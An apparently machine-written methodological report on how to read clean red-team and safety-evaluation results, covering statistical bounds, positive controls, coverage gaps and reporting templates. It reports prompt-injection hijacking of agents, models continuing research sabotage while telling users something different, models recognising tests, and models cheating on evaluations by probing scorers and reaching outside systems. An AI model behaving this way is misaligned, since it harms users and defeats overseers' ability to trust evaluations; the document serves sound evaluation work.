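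The two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean one as the stronger evidence, only when the unsafe rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%. In that range, a clean result changes the odds by a factor of 1.4 to 2, which will rarely be enough to decide anything.

All of this concerns how often a system fails. Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure is strong evidence that a system can fail, and that a clean run, however long, is almost no evidence that it can't. If a customer reproduces a leak and the vendor responds with 520 prompts that produced no leak, the vendor is making a separate claim about how often leaks occur. Both claims may be true, so the vendor's response doesn't refute the customer's finding.

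### What counts as one trial

A failure rate depends on the attack as well as the system. Kaur therefore also uses two rates that describe a whole testing procedure: *q*₁, the chance that it succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Each independent failure contributes |log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]| bits of evidence, and each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

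Suppose twenty expert campaigns against the email assistant all fail. If such campaigns succeed against 30% of unsafe systems and 5% of acceptable ones, the failures provide about 8.8 bits of evidence, which divides the odds that the assistant is unsafe by about 450. If the rates are 5% and 4%, the failures provide only 0.3 bits, and the odds barely change. The rule of three gives the same upper bound on the success rate in both cases, about 14%, because it ignores how well the method separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones.

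A failed attack is evidence that a system is acceptable only if the attack method succeeds more often against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. A method that succeeds 90% of the time against both provides no such evidence, despite its high success rate. If it instead succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% against acceptable ones, a single failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much if unsafe systems fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones half as often.

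These figures hold only if the assessor counts each campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, rewording each after reading the reply, has run one trial, because every message depends on the ones before it. A separate trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. An assessor who counted twenty such campaigns as 2,000 trials would report a bound of 0.15% instead of 14%.

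It can also be unclear how to score a scenario when an automated attacker can retry. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a model to run test conversations and let it return to an earlier point and try another approach, for example when the tested model refused or remarked that it was in a test. One scenario could therefore produce several branches, and the tested model might mention the test in one but not the next. The paper reports the outcome on the last branch, on any branch and as an average over all branches, so that readers can choose which to use.

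### Positive controls

Medical reviewers know that "no events" can mean that nobody looked properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough a study's detection methods were, how many patients it followed, and for how long. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients, but checking thoroughness requires a positive control, which is a run of the same test on a system known to have the flaw.

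For the email assistant, the control could be an old version that leaked contracts. If the assessor's attacks never work on that version either, their failure on the new one is not evidence that it is secure. If they succeed in some campaigns, the share of campaigns that succeed is an estimate of *q*₁. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous abilities as references, but almost never publish how often their tests detect them.

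The control also has to be large enough. Six successes in 20 control campaigns, like the six leaks in 20 reruns, are compatible with a true rate of about 12% as well as 30%. At 12%, with *q*₀ still at 5%, the 20 failed campaigns would divide the odds by less than five, compared with about 450 at 30%. In that case, most of the negative result's apparent strength would come from luck in the control. More control campaigns would narrow the range and are probably a better use of the budget than a few more attacks on the new version.

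A control can also be too easy. An assessor who creates a leaky assistant by switching off every protection learns that the attacks work on an undefended system, but not whether they would expose a subtle flaw in a defended one. A model that recognises tests may also hide a flaw that the control shows openly, which would make the measured *q*₁ too high.

### Prompts that resemble one another

People who build test sets often write a few dozen templates and then vary them. If the assistant resists one version of a template such as "forward the attached contract", it will probably resist the next, so the later versions add little evidence.

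Kaur applies the correction described earlier for runs that share a starting point. With 25 variants of each template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one, so the 520 prompts are worth roughly 153 independent ones. Using 153 in the rule of three would raise the bound from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. Under the same assumptions, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. With either method, the test supports a much weaker claim than 520 independent prompts would.

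The assessor can estimate the correlation by checking whether failures cluster within templates. A clean run has no failures, but the positive control can provide some. If the leaky version fails on almost every variant of three templates and on nothing else, the effective number of prompts is closer to the number of templates than to the number of variants.

### Negative results that stronger attacks overturned

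In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests of whether prompt injection could hijack an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public framework in which an agent carries out an ordinary task and meets hostile instructions in the material it reads. The strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, and the new Sonnet was significantly more robust against known attacks than its predecessor.

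CAISI and experts from UK AISI then developed attacks specifically for this model. They designed the attacks using a random subset of the workplace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, so tailoring the text to particular tasks could not explain the result. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat environments they were not designed for.

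Most attacks in the original test failed. Those failures were valid evidence, but only about a fixed list of attacks that developers had already had time to defend against. A real attacker has no reason to use only those attacks. A buyer who took 11% as a determined attacker's success rate would have underestimated it by a factor of more than seven.

Repetition alone also raised the success rate. Across five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful program or emailing out the user's largest files, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The tasks must therefore have differed a good deal, with attempts at some failing repeatedly. CAISI warns against dismissing a task because its success rate is low, since stealing a user's files does far more harm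 than sending an innocuous email.

The tested model is long out of date, but newer models are also vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The number of successes differed sharply between models, showing that some are much harder to hijack than others.

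Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. An assessor therefore learns more from a failed attack if it has already worked on a robust system. The assessor learns very little if the email assistant resists a message that had only ever fooled a weak model.

### No sabotage in 297 scenarios

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from April 2026, reports a carefully qualified negative result from a good test that met some, but not all, of these conditions. In its simulations, models worked as research agents inside an AI company. Each had to complete a task by itself, such as adjusting the behaviour of a future model, and could have deliberately done it badly. The institute ran 297 scenarios with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and with Opus 4.6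 and Sonnet 4.6, and found no spontaneous sabotage. The automated judge flagged some runs, but human reviewers attributed these flags to errors by the judge.

The institute built the 297 scenarios by varying the purpose of the research, the method and whether the work threatened the tested model's own future. Many scenarios therefore resemble one another, and nobody knows how closely they match the work such agents really do. The rule of three would give a bound of about 1% per model if the scenarios were independent samples of real research work, but they aren't.

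This negative result is better than an earlier one in one respect, because the models tested, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, almost never refused the tasks. Souly and colleagues had also found no sabotage in four older models, but two of those, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused tasks they considered inappropriate. A model that openly refuses to do the research cannot also sabotage it in secret. With so few refusals, nearly all of the later scenarios tested whether the model would sabotage the research.

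Souly and colleagues lacked a positive control. They had no confirmed case of sabotage on which to tune their automated judge, which made tuning difficult, so they relied on human reviewers instead. In the later study, UK AISI partly filled this gap by giving each model a task history in which an agent had already begun to sabotage the work, then recording whether the model continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never.

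This shows that UK AISI can recognise at least some sabotage, and that four models with identical clean results can behave differently under a harder test. When Mythos Preview continued a history that included reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user did not match that reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But a model that continues someone else's sabotage might never start its own, and UK AISI calls the relationship between the two unclear. A fuller control would run the same 297 scenarios on a model deliberately trained to sabotage research.

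A deeper difficulty is that models may know they are being tested. All four models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked to. Souly and colleagues had made their simulation realistic enough that the best of their models identified only 62% of ordinary coding tasks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to spot, perhaps partly because of the tasks themselves. A model might reasonably suspect a test when asked to retrain its own successor.

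If an unsafe model behaves like a safe one whenever it recognises a test, then *q*₁ equals *q*₀, and clean results cannot distinguish the two models, however many scenarios are run. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping detection. UK AISI therefore says that its results cannot show that models will never undermine safety work in real conditions. The results do give reasonable grounds for thinking that these models do not sabotage research readily or clumsily, and evidence that they did would have been worth having.

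### Cheating as a threat to clean results

Some models break the rules of the test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by permitted means. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the scoring software.

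Such cheating inflates capability scores and also weakens negative results, because it shows how much a test for misconduct can miss. UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and that Opus 4.7 frequently wrote no reasoning for the action in question. When asked about what they had done, models described it as wrong less than half the time. Finding neither suspicious reasoning nor a confession is therefore weak evidence that a model behaved properly. Records of what the model did, such as the email assistant's mail log, are better evidence.

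UK AISI searched those records at scale by using another model as a monitor, which it checked against cases of cheating that people had already identified. This check is a positive control for the monitor, and the monitor's detection rate can be used to correct an upper bound on cheating. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of known cases and flags none in 520 independent runs. The upper bound on the rate of *flagged* cheating is 0.57%, so the upper bound on actual cheating is 0.57% divided by 0.6, or about 0.96%. The correction assumes that undiscovered cheating resembles the known cases, which is doubtful if models find methods that reviewers haven't thought of. For this reason, the institute treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds.

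A misconfiguration made one test impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Without the alert, an assessor reading only the score would have seen that the model failed to find the string, and might have counted this as evidence of limited hacking ability. The test was invalid because every model would have failed it.

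Assessors can sometimes discover such mistakes long afterwards. CAISI built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. A similar search could show whether the attacks behind an old clean result reached the model and failed, but only if the assessor kept the transcripts of runs in which nothing seemed to happen.

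## What was not tested, and how to estimate what was missed

Assessors can miss a flaw because they never test the part of the system that contains it, which leaves a coverage gap, or because they test that part and still don't find it. Both happened with one bug in a comparison that Echo, a software security company, published in November 2026. Echo had three AI models search a popular package for handling archive files. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 found the bug, which lets 512 bytes of bad input crash a service. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, quotes Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie on why the other two didn't report it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack.

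A reader who saw only the two models' lists of findings could not tell a coverage gap from a miss. The difference matters because closing a coverage gap means testing a new part of the system, whereas reducing misses means searching the same part again, preferably with a better method.

### Where coverage gaps come from

The customer and the assessor agree on some gaps in advance. For example, the email assistant's vendor might exclude the shared calendar because another company runs it, although an attacker can hide text in an invitation as easily as in an email. Other gaps come from the team's tools, skills and choice of attacker. A team without a tool for altering PDF files will probably send only plain text, and a team in which nobody reads Thai can't judge the assistant's replies in Thai. If the team simulates only attacks by strangers, it also hasn't tested attacks by a colleague who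 can edit a shared folder.

Limited access to the model causes gaps that are harder to see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. White-box access opens all the internal calculations. The paper combines these depths with the amount of information that the developer shares, to form three access levels:

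| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as test methods and the performance of safety filters | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and red-teaming transcripts | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

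The levels concern tests for dangerous capabilities, but the same limits apply to security tests. An evaluator at AL1 can try only a sample of a vast number of possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't simply replace another. Without white-box access, a backdoor would be very hard to find even with the full training data and specification.

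They also match the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. On their reading, AL1 is "best practice", AL2 "the state of the art" and AL3 "more innovative". "Best-practice access" in a report could therefore mean the shallowest of the three levels, so stating what the evaluator could do is more useful.

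Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access, since deeper access makes it easier to steal a model or leak its weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks, for example by letting evaluators work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. That may be optimistic for a small vendor without the staff to run such an arrangement.

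Short testing periods also leave gaps. The EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, so they tend to find only obvious vulnerabilities. A longer period can create a different gap, because the developer may change the model before release and the evaluators won't have tested the released version.

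### Safeguards on and off

A test with the safeguards on shows whether they work, and a test with them off shows how much harm is possible if they fail, so running only one leaves the other question untested. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should run and report both.

Their case study uses models that are now old, but it illustrates the point clearly. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. Testing only knowledge would have made the two models look equally dangerous. Testing only compliance would have missed the difference between o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which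 also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but had answered only 45% of the questions correctly. An attacker who found a way around the safeguards would get much more useful help from o1 than from Gemini.

Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They also say that their thresholds for calling a model dangerous are arbitrary and only illustrate the method.

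The email assistant's equivalent is asking the user for approval before it sends a file. If the assessor tests only with approval requests switched on, a clean result may mean that the assistant ignores hidden text, or that it obeys the text every time and the user keeps refusing. Customers who have switched these requests off need to know which is true.

### Why a silent gap misleads

Suppose a product manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a malicious attachment can hijack the assistant. If a sound test finds nothing, and that result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the estimate should fall to about 2.4%. If nobody tested attachments, it should stay at 20%. If the report contains only the statement "no vulnerabilities found", a manager who wrongly assumes attachments were tested will underestimate the risk by a factor of about eight.

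The error from untested areas usually favours the vendor. Assessors find no flaws in the areas they skip, so a short test can produce better-looking results than a thorough one. It may also misdirect repairs, because the team will work on the areas with findings and leave the unexamined ones alone.

Incomplete checking of findings can mislead readers as much as incomplete testing. Echo tried to build working attacks only for findings that the models had rated High or Critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that Mythos also found a previously known flaw but rated it Medium, so Echo did not try to build an attack for it. Anyone who saw only the validated findings would conclude that Mythos had missed the flaw.

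### A percentage of which list?

Some reports use a coverage percentage to estimate what was missed. If the assessors tested 18 of the 20 attack types on the vendor's list, they can report 90% coverage. The same work covers 40% of a list of 45 types that includes those 18. Both figures are correct, but neither means much unless the report names the list.

Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system can fail. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe the main aim of red teaming as coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of everything that could go wrong. They discuss the criticisms that in-house testers tend to favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name, and that popular lists of risks are too general for the setting where people will use the system. One response was an exercise on cultural and linguistic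 bias across nine countries and languages, organised with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Local participants can add possible failures that a central team would never have thought of. This makes the test better, but it lowers the earlier coverage percentage because the list is now longer.

Coverage percentages can also be high when most combinations are untested. Suppose the email assistant has five channels through which hostile text can arrive, four types of attacker, nine languages and two approval settings, which makes 360 combinations. Nine well-chosen tests can include every channel, attacker, language and setting at least once, so the assessor could claim 100% coverage of all four lists after testing 2.5% of the combinations. Those tests could easily miss a flaw that needs two conditions at once. Most of the 360 may not be worth testing, but someone has to decide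 which ones are, because a percentage counts them all equally.

### Estimating missed flaws from overlap

Coverage measures where the assessors looked. A statistical method called capture-recapture can estimate how many flaws they missed in those places. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of a population when they can't catch every animal. For example, they mark a catch of fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

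The same reasoning applies if two teams search the email assistant separately. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 10 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. If only two flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60.

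Echo's study allows a similar calculation with three searchers. Each model searched three open-source projects once, using the same framework. *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026) reports that the models first raised 446 potential findings, which Echo filtered to 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

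A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen flaws from *f*₁, the number that exactly one searcher found, and *f*₂, the number that exactly two found. For *t* searchers, it is

unseen ≥ [(*t* − 1)/*t*] × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

With Echo's figures, this gives (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20), or about 167 unseen issues. Adding the 121 issues found brings the total to about 288, so the three models together found roughly 42%.

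To see why the formula works, suppose there are *N* flaws and each model has the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. All three models should miss *N*(1 − *p*)³ flaws, exactly one model should find 3*Np*(1 − *p*)², and exactly two should find 3*Np*²(1 − *p*). Squaring the second quantity and dividing by the third gives 3*N*(1 − *p*)³, which is three times the number that all three models missed. Echo's counts fit these assumptions well. They imply that each model found about one flaw in six. At that rate, the expected number of flaws found by all three models is 1.3 out of 288, and the actual number was one.

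The good fit does not rule out a large number of unseen flaws, because the three counts would be the same if the code also contained a thousand flaws that none of these models could ever find. Flaws differ greatly in how hard they are to find. In tests by the security firm Vidoc, described in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a bug in the operating system OpenBSD in three runs out of three, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Chao's estimate is a lower bound because the true number of unseen flaws tends to be higher than the formula gives when some flaws are harder to find than others.

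### What could make the estimate too high

The bound holds only if the other assumptions do, and several probably fail in Echo's study. The most obvious is the assumption that every finding is real. Two models rarely make the same mistake, so most false positives appear on only one model's list. They therefore inflate *f*₁, which the formula squares.

Echo's own checks suggest that the problem is considerable. Echo could not exploit 13 (24%) of the 55 findings that the models had rated High or Critical. If the same share of all the single-model findings were false, the estimate of unseen flaws would fall from 167 to 96. The real share could be higher or lower. Smith notes that GLM-5.3 wrote the test attacks for all three models' findings, so some of the 13 may be real bugs that GLM-5.3 couldn't exploit. Echo also never tested the findings rated Medium or Low. Axios' *Tapping the powers of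 Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a similar false-positive rate, about 30%, for Palo Alto Networks' scans of its own products, though the rate fell after the company taught the model about its environment.

Matching is just as important. If two models describe the same flaw differently and nobody notices, one shared finding turns into two single ones. The formula also assumes that the models are equally good at finding flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Mythos had 25 findings that passed validation, GLM-5.3 nine and GPT-5.6 Sol eight. Less overlap is to be expected when one searcher does most of the finding, and the formula mistakes this for a larger number of unseen flaws. The table changes one assumption at a time:

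| Assumption | Distinct flaws found | Estimated unseen | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings are real, correctly matched and from equally good models | 121 | 167 | 42% |
| 24 of the 100 single-model findings are false | 97 | 96 | 50% |
| Ten pairs of single-model findings are really the same flaw | 111 | 71 | 61% |
| The models' odds of finding a flaw are in the ratio 25 : 9 : 8 | 121 | 141 | 46% |

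Even if every assumption in the first row held, chance would still leave a 95% range of about 213 to 423 for the total, so the models might have found anywhere from 29% to 57% of it.

The models must also search independently. Echo gave all three the same search framework, and if it led them to skip the same code, the estimate is too low. The models also did well on different projects, which reduces the overlap in their findings and raises the estimate when the projects are combined. GPT-5.6 Sol produced six of the seven validated findings on one project, while GLM-5.3 found six on another that the other two models had missed. An analyst with the counts for each project should make three separate estimates and add them.

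288 is not a dependable minimum because there are so many errors in both directions. The more modest conclusion, that three capable models missed a large share of the findable flaws, holds in every row of the table. That conclusion also helps Echo commercially, because it sells a service that runs several models on the same code. Echo calls the study a controlled comparison rather than a comprehensive benchmark. Nobody outside the company can yet check the findings, because Echo is withholding the projects' names until their maintainers have been notified.

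### Different tools or different runs?

Each model searched each project only once, so we can't tell from Echo's data how much of the disagreement comes from differences between models and how much from chance. Contrast Security, another vendor, tested both and reported that three AI scanners agreed on 5% of their findings in the same code, while one scanner run three times reproduced only 17% of its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*). Changing the tool altered the results more than repeating the run did, but much of the disagreement would probably have appeared with a single tool.

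Repeating a scan can catch flaws that earlier scans missed by chance. *Grounded or Gamed?*, from the scanner vendor Semgrep, reports that most models have a detection rate of around 15% per scan for flaws that let a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. If each scan had an independent 15% chance of finding such a flaw, three scans would find it 39% of the time and ten scans 80%. But repeating scans doesn't help with a bug that a model misses every time, as GPT-5.4 did with the one in OpenBSD.

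Scanning two million lines of code cost Contrast about $315, but Contrast put the cost of sorting through the results at around $128,000. An assessor estimating missed flaws may therefore be tempted to run more scanners and skip the checking. False positives would then inflate the count of findings reported by only one scanner, making the estimate worthless.

Capture-recapture is harder to apply to the email assistant than to ordinary code, where two reports of the same bug can point to the same line. If one team uses hidden text in an email to leak a contract and another uses hidden text in a calendar invitation to leak an invoice, they may have found one flaw or two. Counting them as one increases the overlap and lowers the estimated number of flaws, so the teams need to agree on a matching rule before they compare their lists.

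### Using known flaws instead

Another way to estimate misses is to test the search on known flaws. This is a positive control with many flaws instead of one, and it doesn't depend on overlap. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes such a test with 21 known bugs from four software projects. All were logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the old code without the fixes and let it try each bug three times. The model rediscovered 11 of the 21 bugs (52%) with the best of four search methods.

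If a similar search of new code found 60 real bugs, dividing by the 52% detection rate would give an estimated total of about 115. But that rate comes from only 21 known bugs, so it could be anywhere from 30% to 74%, which puts the total between about 81 and 201. The estimate also assumes that undiscovered bugs are as easy to find as known ones, which is doubtful because somebody has already managed to find the known ones.

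Models may also remember known bugs from their training data. When Anthropic asked about the 21 bugs without showing the code, its newest models recalled between eight and all ten of the bugs made public by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 were unfamiliar to every model. Mythos 5.2, the best performer, found five of those nine and ten of the other twelve, so a detection rate based on well-known bugs could be much too high.

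The test also shows that a fixed list may contain only a small share of the bugs in the code. While looking for the 21 bugs, the models found 316 others in the same old code, although another AI model checked them. Anthropic says maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and that it was reporting the other 127.

Most of the misses came from a lack of information. When the researchers told Mythos 5 which rule the software was supposed to follow, the same method found 20 of the 21 bugs instead of 11. Likewise, if nobody has told the email assistant's assessor which files may leave the company and who may receive them, the assessor could watch the assistant send a confidential price list to a supplier and see nothing wrong.

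## What belongs in an assessment record

An assessor who has spent two weeks on the email assistant knows which attacks failed and which parts of the product nobody tested. If her report lists only the attacks that worked, the developer can still fix the flaws she found, but most later readers will lack information they need.

### Who needs the attacks that failed

Suppose the vendor updates the model and a retester runs twelve attack campaigns, five of which succeed. If the earlier record shows that all twelve failed on the old version, the update is the likely cause, since chance would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. If the record contains only successful attacks, the retester can't tell whether the update introduced a new vulnerability or nobody had tried these campaigns before.

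A buyer who reads that a test produced three leaks needs to know whether the assessor made 30 attempts or 300. The Technology Coalition, an industry group, compares 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts, a rate of 50%, with 500 in 10 million, a rate of 0.005%, in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). Buyers often don't get the number of attempts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and attempts.

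Next year's assessor may spend weeks on campaigns that her predecessor already tried without success. Repeating them makes sense if the model has changed, but then she needs the original procedure. An entry such as "prompt injection: no result" doesn't show which messages the predecessor sent or at what point he gave up.

An auditor can't tell from a list of successful attacks whether the calendar withstood fifty attacks or nobody tested it, so they can't use the list to check that the assessor did the agreed work.

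Assessments of ordinary security controls avoid this problem by recording a result for every control, whether or not it passed. In MTSI's *AAIRAF Assessor Checklist v5.3* (2025), a contractor's checklist for AI systems, the assessor similarly rates each item Y, N, P or NA and has space for notes and evidence, so a skipped item leaves a visible blank. Red teams invent many of their attacks as they go, so a skipped attack leaves no blank and someone has to record the omission deliberately.

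A passed control is also a different kind of evidence from a failed attack. One MTSI item is whether the organisation gives AI security adequate money, staff and technology. A vendor could get a "Y" on that item even if its assistant leaks contracts.

### Five outcome states

A record that separates the following outcomes lets each reader see what to do next.

| State | When it applies | What normally follows |
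|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | The forbidden outcome occurred, under a success rule that the assessor fixed before the test | Confirm the finding and fix the flaw |
| Attack failed | The attack reached the system in conditions where it could have worked, and the forbidden outcome did not occur | Keep the result as a baseline for the next version |
| Inconclusive | The test ran, but the evidence fits more than one explanation | Improve the logging or design a different test |
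| Invalid | The test could not have answered its question | Repair the test and run it again |
| Not run | Nobody tested an area that matters to the question | Test it, or have a named person accept the risk |

AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) contains a similar list. AMTSO is a standards body for security testing whose members include vendors and test laboratories, and its June draft covers products that protect AI agents from attack. The draft classes test environment failures as "inconclusive", along with contradictory evidence and chance variation between runs. Recording these separately is better because they require different responses, such as repairing a mail tool that crashed or finding a second source of evidence when a log is contradictory.

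AMTSO's rule for telling a failed attack from an invalid test is that a test case normally counts only if the attack does harm in the same environment with the security product absent or switched off. Attacks can also stop working over time. For example, the server meant to receive the stolen data may go offline, or an update may make the model refuse before the security product has to act. AMTSO therefore suggests running the unprotected attack before and after the main test. If it works only the first time, something changed in between, and the assessor can't assume the product stopped every attack that failed. The email assistant has no separate product to switch off, so the assessor has to rely on a positive control instead.

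The state should apply to each run, not to the scenario as a whole. If a message extracts a contract in three of ten runs, a single "pass" or "fail" would hide the mixed result. Where chance affects the result, AMTSO wants testers to repeat the run and report the distribution of outcomes.

### What stopped the attack

When an attack fails, the vendor needs to know which part of the system prevented the harm, so a record of "attack failed" is incomplete. Under AMTSO's draft, testers record a model's own refusal separately from anything the security product did. If the model refuses an unsafe instruction without demonstrable help from the product, the tester reports the refusal but gives the product no credit for it.

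Suppose an assessor launches 100 attacks on an agent protected by a separate security product. The agent's model refuses 60, the product blocks 30 and ten succeed. A vendor that counted the refusals could advertise 90% protection, although its product stopped only 30 of the 40 attacks that the model did not refuse, or 75%. If a customer used the same product with a model that refused nothing, and the product still stopped 75% of attacks, 25 would succeed instead of ten.

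AMTSO also has categories for partial successes. If a product raises an alarm but the harmful action still goes ahead, that counts as detection but not prevention. Similarly, a model may write that an email looks suspicious and then forward the contract anyway. An automated judge that checks only for expressions of caution could easily score that response as safe.

For the email assistant, the record needs at least four possible entries: the model did not act on the hidden text, a filter blocked the file, the user declined the request, or the cause is unknown. The model, the filter and the approval step can each change independently. The vendor may replace the model in March and relax the filter in June, and a customer can switch off approval requests at any time.

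AMTSO accepts a user's refusal as prevention, but wants it reported separately from automatic blocking, along with whether the approval request gives a reasonable user enough information to decide. In many tests, a script plays the user and declines every transfer, whereas real users in a hurry probably decline fewer.

### What current templates ask for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI opened for comment in January 2026. The draft offers voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, including how to analyse and report results, and CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft's advice on reporting includes stating uncertainty and not generalising beyond the scope of the test. An evaluator could follow that advice by making a claim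 only about email, without reporting that nobody tested the calendar.

CAISI also has a template for evaluation reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends flexible templates, because overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. At a minimum, ISED recommends reporting the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the caveats, and any conflict of interest. Conflicts of interest are easy to forget, but a reader who knows that the vendor paid for the assessment may want a second opinion.

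The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The document expressly excludes red teaming, but much of its advice suits a security record. It says evaluators should acknowledge which aspects they excluded, keep full logs of both the tested model and the automated judge, and note the settings they tried and discarded. They should also record whether safeguards were on and describe any attempts to get around them, including the effects. Tags on each log show whether a run was for debugging, development or the final result. Without them, someone could later add 80 leak-free debugging runs to a suite of 300 and lower a 1% leak rate to 0.8%.

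Only Kaur's template is specifically for red-team tests that find nothing. It has 22 rows, which the evaluator fills in for each model and each category of harm. The rows include the unit that counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and harmful outcomes, the positive control's success rate, and the claim that the result supports. The evaluator must choose the smallest effect worth detecting before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome. The template has no row for invalid runs and no list of what the test left out. The closest it has to such a list is a measure of how far the test inputs are from each kind of real use. That measure would show that the evaluator skipped calendar invitations only if someone had already listed them as a kind of use.

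*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), from a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, takes the opposite approach to Kaur's detailed form. It proposes a card for each result, assembled from data that others have already published, and lets evaluators leave fields empty. Pilot runs and changes made halfway through a test belong in linked documents, such as a plan that the evaluators registered in advance. The card flags information that nobody published, such as the model's settings, but it doesn't show which attacks nobody tried.

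None of these documents is binding. In the table, "required" means only that a user of the template must supply the information.

| Document | Subject | Failed attacks | Untested areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMTSO | Products that protect AI agents | Recommended: results for each category, and cases where the model refused | Recommended as a general principle, but not listed in the minimum contents of a report |
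| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Automated tests, mainly of capability | Recommended in part: full logs, and attempts to bypass safeguards | Recommended |
| Kaur | Red-team tests that find nothing | Required, with exact counts | No row of their own |
| Reuel and colleagues | Published evaluation results | No compulsory fields | No compulsory fields |
| ISED | AI evaluations in general | Not listed separately | Only as part of the caveats |

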